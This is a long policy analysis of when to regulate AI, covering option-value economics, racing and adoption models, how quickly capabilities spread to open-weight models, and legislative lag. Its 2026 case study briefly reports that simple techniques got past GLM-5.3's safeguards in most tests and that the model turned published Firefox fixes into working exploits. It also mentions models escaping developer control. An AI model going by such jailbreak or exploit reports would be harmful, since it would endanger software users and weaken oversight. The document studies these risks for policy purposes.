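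Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. A planner can build on a piece of land now or preserve it for one period, and will learn at the start of the second period which use is better. Building now settles the second period as well. Preserving the land leaves both uses open, so the planner can pick the better one. If *P* is the second-period benefit of preserved land, *B* the benefit of developed land, and E an average over everything that might happen, then

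option value = E[max(*P*, *B*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*B*]).

The left-hand term is the value the planner expects from choosing after the uncertainty clears up, and the right-hand term is the value expected from choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. The planner has to weigh this difference against whatever is lost by not building in the first period.

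The formula does not determine which choice is irreversible. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be as permanent as the damage it prevents, as when a rule forces firms to buy equipment that has no other use. The formula supports Rinehart if a law would lock an industry into a bad design, but it supports early restriction if deployment would release something nobody can recall, such as a model's weights.

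Rinehart also leaves out the expiry date in his comparison with finance. A government's option to restrict a model lapses when enough people have copied it, much as an option to buy shares lapses on a known day. His argument is therefore stronger for software that a bank can withdraw as easily next year as this year than for a model that anyone can download.

Delay also has option value, in the OECD's sense, only if it provides an opportunity to learn more, so a pause during which nobody runs tests has none. Fisher held that the financial version of option value was equivalent to the environmental one, but a reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, divides the financial version into the value of new information and a separate value of postponement that would exist without any uncertainty. Only the value of new information supports the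 argument that a regulator should wait in order to learn.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system could be used for two years and brings benefits of 10 a year. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 80 a year. Benefits count equally in both years.

If society deploys the system at once, the first year is worth 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 on average. Suppose that a year of use reveals any danger, which the authorities can then stop. Society keeps the system in the second year only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, for a total of 11. If society holds the system back for a year and runs a conclusive test, it gets nothing in the first year and 9 in the second. Deploying at once is better because it yields the same knowledge and an average gain of 2 in the first year.

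The answer changes with what the authorities can stop and what the tests can reveal:

| Conditions | Deploy now | Hold back for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities can stop use; tests are conclusive | 11 | 9 |
| Authorities cannot stop use; tests are conclusive | 4 | 9 |
| Authorities can stop use; only use teaches anything | 11 | 2 |
| Authorities cannot stop use; only use teaches anything | 4 | 2 |

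When nobody can stop the use, the second year is worth only 2, like the first, so holding back is better by 9 to 4. The option value in Fisher's formula is 7, the difference between choosing with knowledge (9) and choosing without it (2). Holding back gives up the 2 from the first year, which leaves a net gain of 5. When society can learn only from use, waiting a year gives up the first year's value and society learns nothing, so deploying is again better, whether or not anyone can stop the use.

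If the authorities can't stop use, holding a system back for testing is the better choice if the test would catch a dangerous system more than about 29% of the time. If they can stop it, deploying is better than waiting for a conclusive test only if a year of use would reveal the danger at least 71% of the time. For a hazard that emerges as slowly as that of asbestos, the chance would be far lower.

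If the harm from a dangerous system is 2,000 instead of 80, the first year of deployment is worth 10 − 200 = −190, and stopping a dangerous system after that year raises the total only to −181. Waiting for a conclusive test before deploying is still worth 9. If no test exists, the best choice is never to deploy, which is worth 0. Being able to stop a system prevents later harms but not the first, so a harm trigger makes sense only if society can bear that first harm.

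This qualifies Rinehart's remark about existential risk. When the possible loss is 2,000, detection is worth a great deal, but only if it comes from a test before deployment and somebody has the power to hold the system back while the test runs. This arrangement combines a capability trigger with precautionary powers to enforce it.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a whole economy over many years. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They make the damage proportional to the technology's productivity, reasoning that a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

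Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance that one is coming, even if nobody has adopted the technology. A sector should therefore switch once its gain in current output exceeds its expected loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster arrives now, multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck, and then by the future output and damage at stake. Sectors that could do little damage switch early. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

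In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser harms. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. With the new technology growing at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the last sectors should adopt the new one after about 40 years.

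If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Full adoption takes longer because faster growth makes a later disaster worse and also reduces the loss from delay, since most of the benefits lie so far in the future that missing a few early years hardly matters. The paper's formula implies that the faster technology should still enter its first sectors sooner, after roughly 9 years rather than 18, but should take much longer to reach the dangerous ones. Where potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

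In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore would correct both problems, but a government would need detailed knowledge to set it. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on an unregulated market by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and leaving the others free. This policy combines precaution for specified uses with a reactive approach to the rest.

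The 40-year figure should not be read as advice about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain, and add that faster adoption might be best if other policies could prevent misuse. The planner in their model can also keep a technology out of a sector for decades, while real AI capabilities have tended to spread within months or a few years. The direction of the argument still holds under different numbers. If people learn about a technology over time and some adoption is permanent, waiting has value even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

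### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets nearly the opposite result. In his model, the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything unless AI is in use. He attributes the alternative assumption, that evidence arrives without any use, to Acemoglu and Lensman and calls it "lab learning".

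When adoption is reversible, learning through use is a reason to adopt sooner. It can even justify deploying a system that has an expected loss at first. If the harm from the danger in the worked example rises from 80 to 150, the first year is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so nobody would deploy the system for that year's benefits alone. But if only use can reveal the danger, deploying in the first year provides the knowledge that makes the second year worth 9, and the total of 4 is better than never deploying.

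Irreversible adoption is a reason for caution, and the best policy may be a partial rollout. The example with a cost of 80 shows this if nobody who adopts the system can give it up and, as Gans assumes, the chance of discovering the danger equals the share of adopters. Deploying to everyone is then worth 4 and waiting is worth 2, but deploying to about 64% of users is worth 4.9, because the early adopters reveal most dangers while the remaining users can still stay out. Gans finds that under these conditions an optimistic planner, who would have deployed to everyone anyway, becomes more cautious, while a moderately pessimistic one, who would have deployed to nobody, has a reason to start deploying.

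The disagreement is therefore about how people find out that AI is harmful, and Acemoglu and Lensman list learning from early adoption as a question for later work. No single method will work for every danger. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the Gans study it published, gives the replacement of workers as an example of something that is hard to assess without putting AI on the market. A laboratory can measure how well a model writes reports, but it can't show how employers will reorganise their offices. Learning through use whether AI helps people make biological weapons would mean that somebody had tried to make one. Tests of that capability have often been inconclusive, but even a weak test is better than waiting for such an attempt.

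Schools fall in between. Gans uses them to show the limits of laboratory evidence. AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but it might also give them new ways of learning, and only experience would show which effect matters more. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools to illustrate irreversibility, since it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it is clear that they harm learning. If both are right, it makes sense to try AI in some schools and keep it out of others, which would allow a comparison while protecting some schools from harm that may be hard to reverse.

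Gans considers familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern later systems. His model also assumes that full adoption for one period reveals any danger with certainty, which is optimistic for harms that build up slowly.

Gans adds two policies that would make a reactive approach safer. One is to invest in limiting harm before it occurs, through measures such as cybersecurity. This also reduces the need to learn quickly, because smaller harms are less important to discover. The other is to fund several AI designs at once, because a regulator who finds a flaw in the dominant design can do little if no alternative exists. Gans cites nuclear power, where early military needs steered the industry towards reactors that were not the safest or most efficient available. Collingridge gave similar advice.

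### When two firms decide when to release

The models discussed so far have a single planner who decides for everybody. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, instead models two competing firms. Each can release its AI product in the first period, or test it privately and release it in the second. Release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Private tests catch an unsafe product only some of the time. The two products may share flaws, because companies build on similar models. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows.

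Their formulas show how competition can destroy option value. Suppose a safe product earns the industry 100 in each period and a disaster costs it 100. There is a 52% chance that both products are unsafe; otherwise, both are safe. A period of testing would reveal which. Whoever releases first keeps 70% of the market.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 24 | 14.4 |
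| **Firm releases now** | 29.6 | 22 |

The entries are the firm's expected profits over both periods. Whatever the rival does, the firm expects to earn more by releasing now. Both firms therefore release and expect 22 each, although each would expect 24 if both waited for the test. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the first mover's advantage grows and as the two products become more alike. In some cases a firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait, and releases only because it fears the rival won't.

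Competition can also make firms too slow to release. When tests are poor and the products are alike, each firm would prefer its rival to release first and take the risk, since it can then learn from the rival's experience whether its own product is safe. Both may then wait, although they would earn more in total if they released. Gans worries about this situation, in which nobody learns anything from the delay. Whether firms more often release too early or too late depends on how large the first mover's advantage is, and Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think it is large in AI. A company with more users collects more data for improving its model, and a company with a better model can use it to write the next one.

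If society would lose far more than the firms in a disaster, and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first, the best outcome is for both firms to wait. Choi and colleagues suggest achieving this partly through liability. A firm keeps only part of the benefit of its product, so it should pay for only part of the harm. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the right share is a third. This rule gives a sole developer the right incentives but does not end a race between two. Also, no court could collect a third of the damage from a catastrophe.

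Choi and colleagues also suggest public support for open-weight models, which would weaken the first mover's advantage by giving customers a cheap alternative. But their whole analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, and published weights cannot be withdrawn. Where such measures fall short, they see a case for direct rules based on risk assessments, like the EU's AI Act. They think that competition between countries makes those rules hard to apply and that the United States and China may have to cooperate.

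### Races in which developers choose how careful to be

The firms in the Toulouse paper choose when to release but not how much to spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the second choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at zero. "Enmity" measures how much a team dislikes another's success. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

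If no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself, each settles on a precaution of

*s* = *m* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1,

where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity and *m* is the range of possible capabilities. A large *m* means that skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little. With *m* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a precaution of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, the danger disappears.

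Knowing more about one another makes the teams less careful in many cases. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

| What the teams know | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and a team that knows it is weak may take more risks. This is a problem for rules that rely on testing, such as capability triggers, which require someone to measure what each developer's models can do. If the results become public, they may intensify the race. That risk is another reason to give them only to an inspector bound to secrecy.

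The model contains no regulator, but one is easy to add. If a rule required both teams to take full precautions, nobody would face a disaster, and each team would still win half the time because only the difference in their scores matters. Both would gain from the rule, which supports the observation that developers who race may welcome a restriction that also binds their rivals.

If the rule instead binds only one of two teams, with *m* and *e* at 1, the free team does best with a precaution of about 0.82. It wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% in an unregulated race. Even the bound team is better off than it would be without the rule, because its rival doesn't have to skimp as much on precaution to beat it. This runs against the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its commitment to pause, that the least careful companies would set the pace.

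The result depends on assumptions that may not hold. The free team is careful because it would lose everything in a disaster, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume, with good reason, that firms bear only part of the damage. The bound team takes precautions but stays in the race rather than pausing. A government that considered a rival's victory worse than a disaster would refuse to be the bound team.

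### Where regulation helps and where it costs more than it saves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers under a simple form of regulation. Developers compete in pairs over many rounds, with a small income from each round and a large prize at the end. Careful developers pay for safety, while reckless ones pay nothing and move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. In each round, an inspector may also catch a reckless developer, who then earns nothing for that round. Some developers start out careful and then copy their rival. Over time, the strategies that earn most spread by imitation.

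When the prize is close and far larger than the income from each round, a developer's payoff depends mostly on how fast it reaches the prize. Let *s* now be the speed of a reckless developer relative to a careful one, and *p* the chance that a reckless developer suffers a setback. Two reckless developers share the prize *s* times sooner than two careful ones would, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. The pair is therefore better off careful when (1 − *p*) × *s* < 1, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

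What is best for the pair need not be what spreads. A reckless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, and this temptation raises the threshold. Han and colleagues show that careful strategies prevail only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they divide the possibilities into three zones:

| Zone | Chance of a setback | What developers do without a rule | What a safety rule does |
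|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 33% | Cut corners | Costs more than it saves |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Leaves developers better off |
| Compliance | Above 78% | Take care | Changes nothing |

With more competitors, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, so rules help in more cases. If the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more, and careful developers usually prevail without any rule. A dilemma zone remains, but the problem is reversed. Developers there are more careful than is good for them, and a regulator does better to monitor them less. A government would therefore need to know how close the prize is before deciding whether to encourage caution or risk, and forecasts of AI progress have varied too widely to establish this.

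The innovation zone's apparently strong support for waiting depends on how Han and colleagues count losses. In their model, a setback destroys the developer's own earnings. Some versions spread the harm among the racers, but welfare is still measured by what the racers earn, which leaves out harm to outsiders. Speed may justify a 30% chance of losing one's investment, but not a 30% chance of a pandemic. If each setback also caused outsiders losses worth ten times what a careful developer would have earned, the boundary of the innovation zone would fall from 33% to about 4%. Quicker access to useful AI would raise it somewhat, but outsiders would have to gain a great deal to restore it.

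### Rivals outside the regulator's reach

Every real government controls some developers and has no power over others, but none of these models includes a regulator in that position. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, a planner sets the pace for everyone. Choi and colleagues discuss foreign competition only after their analysis, and the inspectors in Han and colleagues' race can catch any developer.

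In the worked example, a foreign rival can reduce the gain from waiting. In the case most favourable to precaution, nobody can stop use once it begins and tests are conclusive, so waiting yields 9 and deploying yields 4. But a rival abroad may release the same system this year whatever the government does. If the benefits of that release reach everyone, as they might with a free download, the country receives 4 whether it waited or not. Waiting is then never worse than deploying, but its gain shrinks as the rival's release becomes more likely, from 5 when there is no chance of release to 0.5 when the probability is 90%.

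If the benefits go only to those who adopt early while the harm reaches everyone, waiting can leave a country worse off than deploying. If the rival releases the system, a country that has held back suffers the expected harm of 8 in both years and gets the benefit of 10 only in the second, for a total of −6. Holding back is then better than deploying only if the chance that this single rival releases the system is below one in three, even though everything else in the example favours precaution.

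This calculation concerns a year's delay by one country. If the government could also delay the rival, through a treaty or control of the necessary chips, the original figures of 9 and 4 would apply. The value of an early rule therefore depends heavily on how long the capability would take to appear outside the rule's reach.

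## Whether rules can arrive before a capability spreads

Several research groups have measured how quickly AI capabilities spread, so part of the dispute over proliferation now depends on comparing dates. A rule arrives in time only if the wait for a first sign of danger (*T*) plus the response lag (*R*) is shorter than the diffusion lag (*D*). The response lag is the time needed for somebody to test the model and confirm the danger, for officials to decide what to do, and for their decision to take legal effect. A long delay in any one of these steps can use up the whole diffusion lag.

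### How quickly capabilities spread

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Researchers take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look for when a closed model first matched it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that puts models of different ages on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because nobody published a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure matters more to a regulator, because it is the time that passed before anyone could download a model this capable. The lag at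 release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3.

Hacking ability has taken somewhat longer to spread. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162). They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag at release was nearer four or five months.

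*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar figure from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months, so the time available for a response appears to be shrinking.

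These figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may inflate open-weight models' scores on public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Even ten months is a short time to pass a law.

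Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, a government that learned of a capability while the developer was still testing it would have longer than these lags to respond.

### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

METR measures progress with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most tasks, this length is the average time taken by skilled professionals who succeed at the task. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

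At that rate, the horizon grows about threefold in six months and eighteenfold in fifteen. Faster progress doesn't by itself shorten the diffusion lag, but more capability spreads during each month that regulation is delayed. If legislators draft a rule around one year's models, its definitions may also be outdated by the time it takes effect.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

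*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a larger doubt about estimates based on METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models complete in the company's own research, and that length has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. This is a good reason to discount forecasts of automated offices. It is less reassuring about hacking because breaking into a computer, like the tasks METR uses, is self-contained, and the attacker can easily tell whether it has worked.

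### Four routes of spread

All of the lags above concern capabilities that spread through published weights. A capability can also spread because training gets cheaper, a rival imitates the model or somebody steals it.

Cheaper training spreads a capability slowly but to the most people. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $58 million in six months and $11 million in two years. Running the models gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Once a capability runs on such a card, a government can no longer find its users by inspecting data centres.

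Imitating a stronger model can be quicker. A company can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, or hire people who know how the stronger model works. Epoch AI lists both as ways Chinese and open-weight developers might keep up. A law about publishing weights would not prevent either. To prevent distillation, a developer has to notice which customers are collecting answers in bulk.

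Theft could be the fastest way for a capability to spread, since the thief gets the finished model, perhaps before its developer has released it. RAND judged that nobody could yet secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, which suggests that some governments could steal them. But a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so theft may give the capability to only one more country.

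The diffusion lag is the time a capability takes to spread by the fastest route. Suppose a capability would spread in five months through published weights, eight through distillation and eighteen through cheaper training. A perfectly effective ban on publishing weights would add three months to the lag. A perfectly effective ban on distillation alone would add nothing, because the capability would still spread through published weights in five months.

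### How long rules take

Legislatures have taken longer to act than open-weight models have taken to catch up with closed ones, by any of the measured lags. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The state's first law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect fifteen months later and imposed lighter duties than SB 1047 would have.

| Law | Enacted | In force | Main duties for developers of the most advanced models |
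|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
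| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

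The wait between a law's signing and its taking effect can use up much of the time before a capability spreads. California gave developers about three months to comply after signing, Illinois about five and New York a year. The first Illinois audits will come at least seventeen months after the governor signed the bill. Companies need time to hire staff and write procedures, but the five months Illinois allows is already as long as the lag before hacking ability spreads.

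The European Union took longer still. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and legislators had to add general-purpose models during the negotiations. The duties for those models began to apply more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to start a year later. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

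The postponement affects job applicants more than it affects proliferation, because the duties for general-purpose models, which bear more directly on dangerous capabilities, had an earlier start date.

SB 53 took effect before some of the capabilities that worried legislators had appeared, so a law can arrive first. But SB 53 mainly produces information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law makes developers disclose how they manage risk and lets public bodies check what they say. This can shorten the time it takes to find a first sign of danger and confirm it. The law does not let California stop a release, so somebody would still have to decide on a restriction and bring it into force.

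### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. The company recognised the danger before any wide release, so *T* was close to zero. It expected other developers to catch up and gave the model only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

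Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August and at first let only selected security partners use it. By the end of September it was openly available. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's newer Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 too could build complete attacks. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

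Fasano and his co-authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if its rival looks careless. But GLM-5.3 also scores only a little below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, at 160 against 165. This capability took at most about five months to spread.

A new law could hardly have taken effect in that time. If a finished bill had reached a governor's desk on the day of Anthropic's announcement, California's three months for compliance would have put its start in July, just before GLM-5.3 appeared. With New York's year, that would have been the following spring. Testing and debate would have added to the delay, since detecting a capability takes weeks and a legislature can take years to decide. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about a month after the launch.

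Officials who already hold a power can move much faster. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for all its customers the same night. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the directive followed an executive order of 2 June. The whole process still took only days, and no legislature had to vote.

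The order was blunt, covering foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can obey such an order only by cutting off everyone, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality. Anthropic complied but disagreed with how the government handled the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers had lost access for eighteen days, a modest loss compared with the years a mistaken statute can last.

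Both the speed and the easy reversal were possible because the models ran on an American company's servers. The same order would have had no effect on GLM-5.3, which has a Chinese developer and public weights. Contingent statutes and the powers that LawAI's radical optionality would create would also shorten *R* only for developers the government can command.

Keeping the June restrictions would also have worked only temporarily, at best. Less than five months after the directive, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. By then, a foreign user could have downloaded a model with that level of general capability without asking Anthropic or the Commerce Department.

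### Restricting spread at the source

If a government can't make *R* short enough, it can try to make *D* longer. It could require a safety check before a developer publishes weights, set security standards against theft, or make companies watch for customers who are distilling their models.

Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what a ban on publishing weights could achieve. On 3 December, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi was 93 days behind. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, Kimi would still have been available and the gap would have stayed at 93 days. If Beijing had stopped every Chinese company from publishing weights, the gap would have grown by 84 days, to 177.

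An American rule on its own would therefore have given up the benefits of Ergo in exchange for almost no delay. According to AISI, open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it, and do some safety research that would otherwise be impossible. The calculation would change if an American company were about to publish a model better than the best Chinese one. It would also change if both countries adopted the rule, because the lag would then depend on the slower routes of imitation and cheaper training.

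The EU's AI Act has the same difficulty. It covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can fine a Chinese developer that wants European customers, but an attacker can still download the weights from a site in another country.

Chinese developers have shown some restraint without any order from the US or EU. Z.ai began with limited access, and Moonshot went further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account of how it measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. That suggests a narrower kind of restriction, in which a developer removes one dangerous skill and lets the rest of the model spread. How long the removal lasts is uncertain, since anyone with the weights can train the model further. Moonshot's example is also not typical. Axios reported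 in August that Chinese companies were tuning their open-weight models to be better at cybersecurity tasks while some American companies slowed their releases.

Restrictions on chips would reach foreign developers more directly than rules about weights, but they take years rather than months to work, and a Chinese company can keep using the chips it already has. MIRI's proposal avoids this problem by making China a partner in enforcement. Without Chinese cooperation, restrictions at the source can delay the spread of capabilities from American companies and make those capabilities harder to copy, but they can't stop a capability from spreading once a Chinese company has it and decides to publish it.

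### Using the lag to prepare

The alternative is to expect the capability to spread and build defences before it does. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Because training keeps getting cheaper, a government that wanted to contain a capability permanently would eventually have to control people's own machines. Toner thinks it would do better to use the buffer to build defences.

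In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and concentrates AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. To counter misuse, they would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and well-maintained software, rather than rely on a model to refuse harmful requests.

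People who hold this view accept proliferation, but they deny that this means accepting the harm, because a capability that has spread may do little damage if its targets are prepared for it.

The approach has a large advantage over restriction because it doesn't depend on who built the model. A hospital that has repaired its network is safer from attacks that use GLM-5.3, a stolen copy of an American model or later models. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have urged organisations to prepare. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets the appeal as recognising that governments can no longer reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users.

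But preparation has a deadline too. If *P* is the time needed to put a defence in place after somebody notices the danger, the buffer is long enough only if *T* + *P* is less than *D*. Software comes closest to meeting this condition. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start. But after a flaw is found, somebody must still write a repair and users must install it.

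Publishing a repair can even help attackers, because the change shows a careful reader where the flaw is, and software makers often publish repairs before they send them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 a set of repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Mozilla could reduce this danger by delivering repairs sooner after it publishes them. A small clinic whose old equipment no longer receives repairs is harder to help.

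Biology is a worse fit. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the lags AISI and Epoch measured for hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a SaferAI evaluation in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the potentially dangerous ones.

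A government can begin earlier with general defences, such as stockpiling protective masks or requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. These measures are also precautionary, but they put the burden on taxpayers and DNA suppliers rather than on AI developers. That may be fairer if the threat would exist without AI, and less fair if it comes mainly from new models.

Toner's argument is about misuse. A buffer does little to protect against a model escaping its developer's control, because that danger begins with the first developer, before the capability spreads.

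Even for misuse, the buffer depends on the developer temporarily restricting access. Defenders had a head start in 2026 because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public. If it had sold access to everyone in April, attackers could have tried to misuse the model from the first day, with only its safeguards to stop them. Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily, and a competitor short of money might choose differently. A rule requiring a few months of limited access for models with dangerous hacking skills would protect the buffer while giving up far less than a permanent ban.

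## Whether danger can be detected in time

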